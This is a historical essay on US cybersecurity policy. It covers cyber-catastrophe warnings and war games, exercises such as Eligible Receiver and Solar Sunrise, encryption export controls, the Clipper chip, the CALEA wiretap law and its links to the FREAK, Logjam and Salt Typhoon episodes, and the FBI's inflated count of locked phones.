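The Pearl Harbor analogy assumes an enemy with the means and the wish to strike. It was clear in 1941 that Japan had a fleet and a quarrel with the United States, but an attacker's means and intent are what analysts of computer attacks have most trouble establishing. The analogy also makes anyone who asks for evidence sound like the people who missed the signs in 1941. Speakers at a 1998 U.S. Senate hearing used it to argue for acting before any such attack had occurred.

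In 2012, Secretary of Defense Leon Panetta was still warning of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and loss of life, The Christian Science Monitor's *'Cyber Pearl Harbor'* reported. That year the journalist David Perera objected that somebody had issued the warning every year since 1998. In his article, which circulated as Infowarrior's *Stop saying 'cyber Pearl Harbor'*, he allowed that the warnings might have worked, an example of the preparedness paradox. But he thought a catastrophe unlikely, and he noted that the people issuing the warnings never claimed that they had worked.

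### RAND's games

In January 1995 the secretary of defense set up a board on information warfare, and RAND designed a game to help the board. The format, "The Day After ...", came from earlier studies of nuclear proliferation. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes six runs of the game between January and June 1995. The players were senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications and computer industries.

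The game, described in Nextgov's *Geography no safeguard against information warfare* (1996), is set in 2000, when Iran is threatening Saudi Arabia. A logic bomb, a hidden program that does its damage on a signal or at a set time, crashes a passenger train running between cities in the northeastern United States. Cash machines at the two largest bank chains in Georgia malfunction, and the banks' networks shut down. Then CNN loses its satellite signal.

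The designers wrote all this into the script to see what officials would do if it happened, so they didn't test whether a logic bomb could crash a train. The game was useful for that purpose. Players found that nobody in the government was in charge of such a crisis, and they disagreed over whether to let domestic police work and foreign intelligence mix.

But the game also changed what the players believed about the danger. Molander and his co-authors found no consensus on how serious the threat was, but players almost invariably thought it more serious at the end of a session than at the start, and the designers' own opinions had shifted the same way. They explained that the longer anyone studied the subject, the more hard problems without solutions they saw. That may be right, but one would also expect people to become more worried after spending hours imagining a disaster in detail. To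 separate the two effects, RAND would have needed a second group of officials who studied the same technical facts without the train crash.

In their short summary, *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace*, the designers, Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996), called the threat "now largely a hypothetical problem" and accepted that commercial developers might build adequate protection without being told to. They recommended that a White House office lead on the issue and begin by assessing how vulnerable the country was. They also recommended a study of a "minimum essential information infrastructure", the systems, procedures and incentives that would keep the country working during an attack.

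The scenarios got more attention than the caveats that came with them. In June 1996 The Christian Science Monitor's *US Worries About Growing Threat Of 'Cyberwar' in Information Age* described a hypothetical world in which planes and trains crash and "history's mightiest military is paralyzed", then cited RAND's finding that information warfare has no front line. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists told Nextgov that war games of this kind had "a lot of influence" because of the rank of the people who played them. The security specialist John Pescatore thought that centralising policy in the White House was a bureaucratic response, and pointed out that there was no money for protection apart from one large messaging project.

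### Eligible Receiver

In June 1997 the military ran Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise that included a real test and gave most participants no warning. About 30 to 35 people from the NSA formed a red team, a group that plays the enemy, and posed as hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba. They used only equipment and software that anyone could obtain.

Later accounts of the Eligible Receiver 97 exercise often confuse its simulated and real events. According to Security Magazine's *Four Days in June*, the attack on the power grids and emergency telephone lines of eight cities was a tabletop game that supplied the background, while the red team really did break into US Pacific Command's computers. The exercise also included simulated events that people outside the government didn't know about for twenty years. In newly declassified papers, Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*,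 found hostage-taking at satellite tracking stations in Guam and Hawaii, and a ship hijacking that participants acted out at sea.

The real intrusions were alarming enough. Keith Abernethy, who chose the red team's targets, recalled that the defenders were on the run by the third day, when his side had used about 30 per cent of its capability. Documents that Sobczak obtained under the Freedom of Information Act showed that the Defense Information Systems Agency needed months to fully restore its systems (*A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years*, 2015).

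The claim about the power grid rests on much weaker evidence. In July 1998 Hamre, the deputy secretary of defence, told an audience in Aspen that the Pentagon "didn't really let them take down the power system" but had made the red team prove that it knew how. He didn't explain what counted as proof, and the Pentagon refused to release the evidence. The electricity companies, which could have judged whether the method would work on their equipment, took no part in the exercise. One of the methods that did become public was poor. The red team planned to email as many people as possible to say that the 911 emergency number had failed, assuming that they would all ring 911 to check and overload it. Smith objected that people would expect to hear such news on television, that many Internet users were used to hoaxes, and that many of the people who relied most on 911 had no email.

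Sobczak quotes a scholar who called Eligible Receiver "a myth that functions even without proof". Secrecy could also hide the opposite error, an understatement of the threat. Herb Lin of Stanford University told Sobczak that organisers of military exercises often restrain attackers who win too quickly so that the rest of the exercise can go on. Readers of the official report, he said, may then not realise how much damage the hackers could have done. Abernethy and the head of the red team, Michael Sare, have campaigned for years to have the exercise's records released, which lends their account some credibility.

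The exercise also exposed confusion, evident without technical proof, about who should respond to a computer attack. Marine Corps General Michael Byron noted how hard it was to tell a series of crimes from an attack on the country, a distinction that determines whether the police or the military should respond. No military commander was responsible for handling a computer attack, so the staff of the Joint Chiefs took over the simulated war, which would have been illegal in a real conflict.

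### Solar Sunrise

Eight months later, in February 1998, the Pentagon thought a real attack had begun when intruders broke into at least 11 unclassified military systems, most of them at Air Force bases. The United States was then sending 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf because Iraq was refusing to let weapons inspectors into certain sites. Investigators traced some of the traffic through Emirnet, an Internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq, according to the National Security Archive (2023). Hamre told Bill Clinton that the break-ins might be the first shots of a genuine cyber war, according to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*. The FBI's *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (1998), a memo to its field offices, records that their scale and timing had raised "major concerns" at the Pentagon.

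The Air Force had reported the intrusions to the FBI on 3 February. On 25 February, agents with a search warrant based partly on a wiretap visited the homes of two teenagers in California. Both confessed in front of their parents, according to a memo by the FBI's director, Freeh (1998). An Israeli teenager, Ehud Tenenbaum, had been coaching them.

It took investigators 22 days to shift their suspicion from Iraq to two schoolboys. They had suspected Iraq because of the timing of the intrusions and the link to Emirnet. The Emirnet link was poor evidence, because intruders routinely go through other people's computers to hide their location. The Air Force had learned this in 1994, when investigators of the Rome Laboratory break-in saw data going to Latvia and feared an eastern European spy. Two young men in Britain turned out to be using the Latvian computer as a stepping stone. When Smith asked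 the Pentagon in June 1998 to compare the two cases, a spokesperson told him that none of the top officials dealing with the subject had held the same post in 1994.

Hamre had called the intrusions the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen. The Register reported that the intruders had exploited a well-known flaw in the Solaris operating system, for which a patch had been available for months. Ziese, the Rome Laboratory investigator, dismissed the boys as "ankle-biters".

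People who took the case seriously answered that if children could do this, a hostile government could do far more. The argument is sound within limits. The boys never touched a classified system, but they did get into the logistics, administration and accounting systems that the military uses to send forces abroad, and an enemy could have done harm there. A 1999 Department of Defense briefing for the Joint Chiefs concluded that the case "Confirmed ELIGIBLE RECEIVER findings". It did confirm the findings the briefing listed, which concerned unsettled law, poor warning and inadequate detection equipment, but it did not test whether anyone could black out a city. Not every intruder of that period was a teenager, and the long-running Moonlight Maze intrusions, which investigators traced to Russia, belong with the threats that officials understated.

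### From a commission to a military command

Clinton had created the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection in July 1996, a few weeks after Deutch's testimony. According to the Department of Commerce (1997), it had ten members from the federal government and ten from outside. Robert Marsh, a retired Air Force general, led it. Slides in the Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1* show that officers briefed the commission on the exercise on 26 June 1997. Industry was unenthusiastic, and Washington Technology (1997) quoted a forecast that the commission would turn into "a bureaucratic exercise".

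The commission, which reported in October 1997, was less alarmed than the politicians. It had found no evidence of an impending computer attack that could cripple the country's infrastructure, but it worried about how many people had the means to attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine printed an estimate that 17 million people worldwide had the skills for a computer attack in 1996, or about one for every 24 personal computers. That estimate depends entirely on how much skill a person needed to be counted, and it doesn't show how many of the 17 million would want to attack anything.

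The commission's remedies were modest too. It wanted to double federal spending on infrastructure protection from $250 million to $500 million a year, mostly for research. It proposed an office in the White House, a lead agency for each industry, and "clearinghouses" where companies could share information about attacks. The clearinghouses were a response to the commission's finding that victims reported only about 17 per cent of attacks to the police, because they feared damage to their reputations, lawsuits and new regulation.

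Clinton adopted much of this in May 1998 in Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63), which gave each critical industry a federal agency responsible for working with it. Later presidents replaced the directive but kept this basic arrangement, and Congress has since written it into law.

PDD-63 also formally authorised the FBI's National Infrastructure Protection Center to analyse threats, issue warnings and coordinate investigations. Michael Vatis, its first director, told the National Security Archive that the center had already opened that February, during Solar Sunrise, and that having one body coordinate the case helped to end it quickly. In October 1999 the center had 79 FBI employees and 28 people from other agencies. Most of its work moved to the new Department of Homeland Security in 2003 and now belongs to that department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which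 publishes warnings about vulnerabilities and helps companies and local governments defend themselves.

The clearinghouses became information sharing and analysis centers, or ISACs. Banks opened the first in 1999, and other industries, including electricity and health care, followed. Member companies report attacks, and the staff remove the names and send warnings to the other members. The centers don't depend on predictions of catastrophe, since a bank wants to hear about an ordinary fraud that has just hit a competitor.

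The Pentagon set up the Joint Task Force for Computer Network Defense in December 1998. Two renamed successors followed it before US Cyber Command took over in 2010. Martelle writes that Eligible Receiver led directly to the task force, although the GAO's warnings about Pentagon networks had also added to the pressure for one. The exercise's link to Cyber Command is looser, because the military had a more recent reason to reorganise after a foreign intelligence service got malicious software onto its classified networks in 2008. Cyber Command became a full combatant command in 2018, with the same status as the command that controls nuclear weapons. It defends military networks and attacks foreign ones, a far wider job than the small task force had.

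### A blackout, a pump and a laptop

The attacks on utilities in Eligible Receiver were fictional, and for years afterwards people looked for a real one. Three announcements seemed to identify one but proved wrong.

On 8 November 2009 the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, relying on unnamed sources, blamed hackers for a 2007 blackout in Brazil. The next day *Wired* reported that the cause was soot. Brito and Watkins note that the utility, the operator of the national grid and the energy regulator had each investigated and concluded that dust and soot on the insulators of high-voltage lines had caused the failure. Richard Clarke and Robert Knake nevertheless repeated the hacking story in their 2010 bestseller *Cyber War*. They also suggested that a worm had contributed to the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Canada, although the official investigation had ruled this out in 2004.

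On 8 November 2011 a pump failed at a small water district near Springfield, Illinois. Two days later a state intelligence centre, where police and federal agencies pool reports, circulated a notice that someone had entered the control system from a Russian Internet address and burned out the pump. Joe Weiss, a consultant on industrial control systems, made the notice public a week after that, and newspapers reported what looked like the first destructive foreign attack on an American utility. The evidence was a Russian address in the log beside a contractor's username, which a phone call to the contractor would have explained before anyone wrote the notice. On 22 November the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security said they had found no sign of an intrusion. The contractor, Jim Mimlitz, then told *Wired* that he had logged in while on holiday in Russia that June, five months before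 the pump failed, because the utility had asked for his help.

The Vermont story was corrected faster. On 30 December 2016 the *Washington Post*, citing unnamed officials, reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the American electricity grid through a utility in Vermont. The government had just published technical traces of Russian hacking for companies to search for, and the Burlington Electric Department had found a match on one laptop. The utility said the same evening that the laptop was not connected to the grid, and the *Post* corrected its story. By 2 January the paper reported that the utility had apparently not been a target. An employee had checked a Yahoo email account, and the laptop had connected to one of the addresses the government had published, which much innocent traffic also used.

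In each case, someone had real data and a ready-made explanation for it. The explanation was not absurd, least of all in Vermont, since hackers had cut off electricity in Ukraine a year earlier. But the people who announced the attacks had not examined the equipment, and their claims did not last once someone did.

### Brito and Watkins and their critics

Brito and Watkins wrote *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* in 2011, when Congress was considering several large bills on computer security. They examined the two works that advocates cited most, *Cyber War* and a December 2008 report by a commission of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The commission told the next president that the country was losing a battle in cyberspace and that the government should regulate cyberspace.

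The CSIS report cited some cases of espionage and noted that outsiders probed Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins compare a probe to trying a doorknob to see whether it is locked, which even an unskilled intruder can do. A congressman said federal networks were probed more than a million times a day, while a Pentagon official gave a daily figure of 360 million for his department alone. They must have been counting different things, and none of these counts bears on the power grid.

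Clarke and Knake describe an attack in which refineries explode, chlorine escapes from chemical plants, airliners collide and several thousand Americans die, all within fifteen minutes. "These are not hypotheticals," they write. But most of the evidence a reader can check concerns attacks that flood a website with traffic, such as those on Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008. Clarke and Knake themselves call such attacks primitive, but they argue that the attackers are saving their better weapons, which treats the absence of evidence as a reason for alarm. Their claim that foreign hackers have planted logic bombs throughout the American grid relies on anonymous sources. The *New York Times* review of the book cited a *Wall Street Journal* article as support, but that article's claim also came from anonymous intelligence officials. Brito and Watkins compare this to 2002, when Dick Cheney cited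 a newspaper story that his own administration had leaked.

*Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, agrees with Brito and Watkins on much, including the secrecy, the "somewhat hysterical tone" of *Cyber War*, and the large defence contractors who had moved into the field for the money. But researchers had been discussing the problems long before the contractors arrived, and a seller's greed doesn't make the danger imaginary. The post answers the comparison with doorknobs by saying that someone whose doorknob rattles thousands of times a day lives in a bad neighbourhood. That is fair, but everyone on the Internet faces the same rattling, because automated programs try every address they can find. It is a good reason to lock the door, but weak evidence that anyone has singled out the power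 company.

The best argument from Brito and Watkins's critic is about accidents. No hacker caused the 2003 blackout, but it showed that a local fault could spread through the grid, and an adversary could deliberately cause whatever can happen by accident. This shows how bad the harm could be, but its likelihood depends on whether an attacker can reach the right controls, knows what to do with them and wants to cause harm. The blackout, which began partly with overgrown trees touching power lines, is little evidence of that. The critic has firmer evidence that Brito and Watkins were wrong to treat website flooding as the only verified kind of attack. In 2000 a man who had worked on the control system of an Australian sewage network used a radio and a laptop to release hundreds of thousands of litres of sewage.

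They disagree most about whom to trust. The CITP author argues that nobody demands a public count of foreign spies before funding the CIA, and that the government should rely on computer security experts in the same way. Brito and Watkins would point to Iraq. But there the Energy Department's experts were right about the aluminium tubes, and the administration preferred other people's opinions. This suggests that relying on experts in secret requires Congress, or someone else outside the agency making the claim, to hear from the experts who disagree.

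*The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists* (2014), by the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, tests the rhetoric in a different way, by counting cyber incidents between states. Of the 126 pairs of states that were active rivals between 2001 and 2011, only 20 had any. The incidents were limited in size and frequency, and most took place between neighbours, which would be surprising if distance no longer mattered. If computer attacks were as cheap and devastating as the scenarios assume, more rivals should have used them.

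The count covers only incidents that became public, so it misses spying that stayed secret. It is also much stronger evidence against a permanent cyber war than against the risk of a single catastrophe. If the risk of a catastrophe were 2 per cent a year, which would justify substantial spending on the power grid, there would still be about an 80 per cent chance of eleven years without one.

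## Encryption controls and wiretap mandates

In the 1990s, some American officials warned that intruders would break into the country's networks, and others warned that police and spies would soon lose access to them. The government responded by limiting the strength of exported encryption, promoting a telephone encryption chip whose keys it could obtain, and requiring telephone companies to build networks that could be wiretapped. The chip failed, but the export limits left software with weak settings that attackers could still exploit in 2015. Chinese intruders later reached some of the wiretap systems, though how far the wiretap law is to blame is still disputed.

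### What officials feared

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. By the early 1990s anyone with a home computer could use encryption. The White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) acknowledged that it protected business secrets and personal privacy, but warned that "terrorists, drug dealers, and other criminals" could use it too.

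The telephone problem was separate and had already begun. Police had traditionally tapped a suspect's phone by attaching equipment to the pair of copper wires serving the suspect's home. New services made this method unreliable. If a suspect forwarded calls, the exchange sent them elsewhere and they never reached those wires. A mobile phone had no wire to tap, and some mobile exchanges could handle only a few taps at once.

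Sceptics asked for examples, and in April 1994 the FBI gave Congress 183 cases in which technology had hindered court-ordered surveillance. Of the first 91, about a third involved mobile networks and another third involved features such as call forwarding. The list probably favoured the FBI's case, because the FBI wanted the law and had gathered the examples in an informal survey. It is also hard to compare with the 976 wiretaps that courts authorised in 1993, because it covered several years and included orders to record dialled numbers. Still, few other warnings in this history came with a list of actual cases. The warning about encryption had much less evidence, because criminals seldom used encryption yet.

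### Forty-bit keys

Federal rules treated exporting encryption like selling munitions, as Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* put it. A company needed a licence, and from 1992 it could get quick approval for mass-market software if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup> possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. An eavesdropper can try keys until the message makes sense, and the table gives the time needed to try them all.

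| Key length | Typical use in the 1990s | At a million keys a second | At a billion keys a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Exported software | 13 days | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | The US government's own standard, DES | 2,300 years | 2.3 years |
| 80 bits | The Clipper chip | 38 billion years | 38 million years |
| 128 bits | Browsers sold inside the United States | about 10<sup>25</sup> years | about 10<sup>22</sup> years |

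A search through all possible encryption keys finds the right one, on average, halfway through. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a 40-bit message from the Netscape browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and two larger computers that were mostly idle. A foreign intelligence service could have done this much faster, so the 40-bit limit on exported encryption let the NSA read foreigners' traffic but also let others read it.

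The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress had requested, recommended that policy promote the wide use of encryption. The panel, most of whose members had received secret briefings, concluded that the public could debate the policy sensibly without the classified material. It favored looser export controls but noted that ending the controls would not by itself guarantee American companies a market abroad.

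The US government relaxed the rules in stages. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019), a history of these controls, describes how the European Union abolished its internal controls on encryption in 2000 and the Clinton administration then lifted restrictions on exports to EU members and some other Western countries. The Commerce Department still administers some American encryption rules, and in June 2026 it applied its export powers to AI models.

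### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip was meant to give people strong encryption that police could still decrypt. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented it as part of a voluntary programme with industry. The NSA designed the chip, and the standards agency NIST adopted the design, even though Congress had made NIST responsible for civilian computer security in 1987.

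The chip used key escrow, which means that a third party keeps a copy of the key. Denning (1993), in *The Clipper Chip*, an early technical summary, describes two escrow agencies that each held part of the key to every chip. A tap worked as follows:

1. The two telephones agreed on a fresh key for the call.
2. Each chip sent a short extra field containing that key, scrambled with the chip's own permanent key, and the chip's serial number.
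3. Police with a court order recorded the call and read the serial number.
4. They took the number to both agencies, combined the two parts of the permanent key, and used it to unlock the key for the call.

Neither agency could listen in alone, which was a safeguard against a single corrupt official. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objected on the day of the announcement that the administration had settled the question before any public discussion and would use its leverage to make equipment manufacturers adopt the chip (EFF 1993).

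The leverage was not enough, and apart from government orders, almost nobody bought a telephone with the chip. Criminals could avoid it by buying something else, and free encryption software was already spreading, so the police stood to lose the targets they had cited. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys the American government held. The algorithm was secret, so outside experts couldn't check it properly.

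In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the chip checked the extra field with only a 16-bit code. A user could try random fields until one passed, which took up to about 65,000 attempts, or roughly 40 minutes. The user would then have strong encryption that the police could not unlock. The flaw embarrassed the government, but it probably wasn't why buyers stayed away, since anyone who disliked escrow would have welcomed a way around it.

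The export limits took effect because they didn't depend on customers. A company that ignored them risked prosecution, and the easiest way to obey was to ship a weaker product. The limits lasted only until companies losing foreign sales and experts who thought the controls pointless persuaded the administration to give way.

### The wiretap law

Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) in October 1994. A sponsor said its purpose was to "preserve the ability of law enforcement officials to conduct authorized electronic surveillance". *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), an order by the Federal Communications Commission, summarises the requirements. A carrier must be able to intercept a subscriber's communications, obtain information about who called whom, and deliver both to the government, unobtrusively and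 while protecting everyone else's privacy.

The law doesn't let the police dictate how a carrier designs its network, and a carrier that follows an industry standard counts as compliant. It also doesn't require a carrier to decrypt what a customer has encrypted unless the carrier supplied the encryption and holds the key.

CALEA lasted because it required nothing of the public. It applied to a limited number of regulated companies, Congress authorised $500 million to help them convert older equipment, and manufacturers built the intercept functions into their products. In 2005 the FCC extended it to broadband providers and to Internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network, and a federal appeals court upheld this the next year.

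### FREAK and Logjam

When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers first agree on an encryption method that both support. During the 1990s, software makers included weak, export-grade methods so that American servers could talk to foreign browsers. These methods stayed after the rules changed because removing them might cut off customers with old software, and leaving them in seemed harmless. *Attack of the week* (2015), a post on cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, Cryptography Engineering, explains that people had stopped worrying because modern browsers didn't offer these methods and hardly any servers were thought to accept them.

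Both reasons were wrong. In March 2015, about five million of the 14 million sites with browser-trusted certificates (36.7 per cent) still accepted export-grade encryption, according to *The legacy of export grade cryptography*, a set of slides on the episode. Several popular browsers also had a bug that let them accept a weak key they hadn't requested.

A team led by Karthikeyan Bhargavan at the French institute INRIA discovered the resulting attack, as Lever (2015) reported for AFP, and called it FREAK, for "Factoring RSA Export Keys". The opening messages of a connection travel before the browser and server have a shared key to protect them, so an attacker who controlled the network between them could change the browser's request to ask for the weak method. The server then sent a 512-bit RSA key, which the attacker could break by factoring a large number into its two primes. In 2015 this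 took several hours on rented computers and cost about $100. Many servers reused the same weak key for a long time, so the attacker could do the work in advance.

In March 2015, the Australian state of New South Wales let some residents vote online in an election, using a voting page that loaded code from an outside company's server that was vulnerable to FREAK. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) explains how an attacker could have used that server to compromise votes. Researchers had published the flaw less than two weeks before voting began, and about 66,000 people had voted by the time the operators fixed it.

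Logjam, announced two months later, was a similar attack on Diffie–Hellman, a different way of agreeing keys, and exploited a flaw in the protocol rather than in the browsers. The hardest part of breaking a Diffie–Hellman exchange depends only on a large prime number that the server chooses, and many servers used the same one. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues did that part of the work once for the most common 512-bit prime and could then attack 80 per cent of the servers that accepted the export option.

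The Logjam researchers also estimated that a government could break a 1,024-bit prime, and that breaking the most common one would expose connections to 18 per cent of the million most popular secure sites. No export rule required those sites to use 1,024 bits, so part of the weakness came from ordinary neglect. Software often keeps obsolete options that no government asked for. But the export rules introduced methods that were deliberately weak, and in that sense FREAK and Logjam are a policy legacy.

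*A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) describes a third attack, DROWN. It used a 1990s protocol and its 40-bit ciphers to break modern connections to servers that shared a key with an old system.

The known harm from FREAK and Logjam is small relative to the number of vulnerable sites. Nobody has documented a criminal using either attack, though an eavesdropper would leave few traces, and an attacker needed a position on the network between the victim and the site. Adrian told Threatpost that fixing both meant changing ciphers, "which is not difficult", and that about 1 per cent of servers still accepted the weak Diffie–Hellman option. The weakness had nevertheless remained for some fifteen years after the rules were relaxed.

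### Salt Typhoon

In September 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese hackers, whom investigators call Salt Typhoon, had broken into American telecommunications companies. The victims included AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. By 2025 the FBI had counted targets in more than 80 countries and notified roughly 600 organisations.

The official findings are narrower than some of the commentary. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, said the intruders had stolen customers' call records, listened to or read the private communications of a limited number of people, mainly in government or politics, and copied information subject to court-ordered requests. The targets included Donald Trump and JD Vance.

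Critics of CALEA saw the hack as the disaster they had predicted. EPIC, a privacy group, attributes the hack's success to the systems the law made carriers build. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said that these systems "became an open door for Chinese intelligence". But a senior FBI official, quoted in Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024), said that the intruders had reached the wiretap systems but had not always come in through them. At two of the companies, they were exploring other parts of the network before they moved to the CALEA equipment. The FCC says the intruders got in through publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses.

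It is less clear what the hackers could do once inside. In the security policy newsletter *American Diplomats to Fight Propaganda … on X*, Uren (2026) infers from press reports that they got into the portals carriers used to track wiretap requests but could not control the intercept equipment. China could still use a list of wiretap targets to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching. Nextgov's *Senator says AT&T and Verizon blocked release of Salt Typhoon security reports* (2026) reports that several carriers' intercept systems were compromised, but it is unclear whether this includes more than the portals. Mandiant's security reviews for AT&T and Verizon might settle the question, but Senator Cantwell says the two carriers stopped Mandiant from handing them over.

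What critics warned about has happened elsewhere. In 2004 and 2005, somebody secretly switched on the intercept functions in Vodafone Greece's exchanges and copied the calls of about 100 people, including the prime minister. Vodafone hadn't bought the feature, but the manufacturer had included it in the software because some countries required it.

CALEA does not fully explain the theft of the lists. Carriers received wiretap orders before 1994 and would have kept records of them under any law. Intruders also got such records from the FBI. Bloomberg Government's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026) reports that the breach affected the networks the bureau uses to manage wiretaps. The bureau had opened an inquiry on 17 February 2026, and according to Insurance Journal's article of the same title (2026), the stolen data may have included the results of electronic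 surveillance and personal details of people under investigation. Uren describes the breach as linked to China and says the intruders got in through a commercial Internet provider.

Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, describes a June 2022 report that CISA commissioned and then withheld for four years. The report identified "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks, including in SS7, the old signalling system that carriers use to route calls to one another. Senator Ron Wyden says that publishing it in 2022 would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks. That is possible but hard to show. One former official told Gallagher that the intruders used SS7 for some early reconnaissance, but that official and another said it was not how they got in. Standards that forced carriers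 to patch known flaws would have helped more than a repair to SS7, and Congress might not have passed such standards.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*, reports on an August 2026 House inquiry, which found that three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment and network connections in the United States after regulators moved against them, and that one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. Its presence on those routes doesn't show that the carrier helped Salt Typhoon, because traffic crosses many networks.

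The FCC has reversed its position on what CALEA requires. In January 2025, five days before the change of administration, it ruled that the law obliges carriers to secure their whole networks against unlawful interception, which would include changing default passwords and patching known flaws. In November 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew the ruling. The FCC now reads the requirement as covering only interception inside a carrier's own switching premises. It says the earlier commission should have written rules after public comment, and it prefers the security measures that carriers have promised voluntarily. The new reading is closer to the statute's wording, but it means that CALEA compels carriers to build intercept systems without imposing a general duty to protect the networks around them.

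### The FBI's count of locked phones

Phone encryption became an issue again after 2014, when Apple and Google began encrypting phones by default. The FBI called the result "going dark", and for about seven months in 2017 and 2018 it cited a count of locked devices to support the warning. It said that in the 2017 fiscal year it had been unable to open 7,775 devices that it had legal authority to search. FBI director Christopher Wray said in January 2018 that each was "tied to a specific subject, a specific defendant, a specific victim", according to the ABA Journal's *FBI overestimated the number of encrypted phones*.

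In May 2018 the FBI admitted that its published count of encrypted phones connected to crimes was wrong. According to WLRN's *FBI Over-Counted Encrypted Phones Connected To Crimes* (2018), a method introduced in April 2016 drew on three databases and counted the same phones more than once. The *Washington Post* put the true figure between 1,000 and 2,000, and an internal estimate was about 1,200. The published count was some four to eight times too high. Counting every phone once in each of three databases would only triple the total, so there must have been other errors unless the *Post*'s figure was too low.

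The FBI's count of 7,775 phones was twelve times the 650 that Wray's predecessor, James Comey, had reported the year before, and the increase should have prompted someone to check the method. The mistake looks more like carelessness than deceit, but it went uncorrected while it was useful. The FBI promised an audit, and critics were still asking for the result two years later. In Nextgov's *FBI Stands Firm on ‘Going Dark’ Problem While Acknowledging Inflated Data* (2018), officials maintained that the problem was still serious. That is a fair claim about 1,200 phones, but it describes a much smaller problem than the one the FBI had reported.

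The FBI had already lost some credibility in the best-known dispute over a locked phone. After the 2015 mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, the bureau went to court to make Apple help open a gunman's iPhone, then dropped the case when an outside company found a way in. According to the EFF, the Justice Department's inspector general later found that poor communication inside the FBI had led the government to make false statements about needing Apple's help.

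### What police have lost

Encryption has kept some evidence from investigators. Before two men attacked an exhibition in Garland, Texas, in May 2015, one of them exchanged 109 encrypted messages with a terrorist overseas, and Comey told senators that December that the FBI still couldn't read them. Nobody knows whether reading them in time would have helped. After the Pensacola naval base shooting of December 2019, the FBI needed more than four months to get into the gunman's iPhones without Apple's help. Data on the phones showed that he had been in contact with al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen for years.

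The wiretap figures are less alarming than the warnings of the 1990s. Courts authorised 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, more than three times as many as in 1993. This proves little about the original warning on telephone calls, because CALEA was in force and may be why the taps worked. It is better evidence about encryption, because the government had given up Clipper and relaxed the export limits by 2000. Officials first reported wiretaps defeated by encryption in 2012, when there were four. These reports omit cases where police expected encryption and never applied for a wiretap, and they do not cover seized phones. The 1990s forecast partly came true about twenty years late, when Apple and others made strong encryption automatic.

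Much of the debate is now about whether companies can keep a key for the police without others stealing it. Supporters of access point out that Apple already guards the keys that approve its software updates. But a company uses those keys rarely and lets few people handle them, while it would use a key for police requests thousands of times a year, for agencies in many countries. The thefts from the carriers and from the FBI's own network have strengthened the opponents' case.

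American advice has only partly followed the evidence. After Salt Typhoon, CISA told people at risk to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, which only the sender and the recipient can read. The FBI recommended "responsibly managed encryption", its term for encryption that a company can still unlock for a court order. Other governments continue to press for access. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British customers after the government reportedly ordered it to provide access. That August the US director of national intelligence said Britain had agreed to drop the demand as it applied to Americans. Meanwhile, police buy tools that exploit flaws in phones. This requires no new law and leaves other people's encryption intact, but it works only until the manufacturer fixes the flaw.

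## Threats that were understated

The Salt Typhoon hackers broke into American telephone companies partly through publicly known flaws. Neglected flaws like these have done far more proven damage than the kinds of attack predicted in cyber-doom scenarios, and specialists had usually warned about them in time. Specialists were warning about networked computers as early as 1967.

### The Ware report

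In the early 1960s, officers protected computers that held secrets by locking them in guarded rooms. This stopped working when the Defense Department began buying time-sharing computers, which many people could use at once from terminals that could be miles away. In 1967 the department's research agency, ARPA, formed a task force on the problem under Willis Ware of RAND, who later advised the screenwriters of *WarGames*.

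The Defense Science Board task force report *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970) concluded that whether a computer system could be secured depended on who could reach it. In a closed environment, every user had a security clearance, guards protected the terminals, and protected lines carried the traffic. Existing technology could make such a system acceptably resistant to attack. It could not secure an open environment, where people without clearances worked at unprotected terminals over unprotected lines. The report advised against keeping sensitive information on an open system unless the owner could accept a significant risk of disclosure. It also called for a technical body to certify systems and for manufacturers to build in controls from the start.

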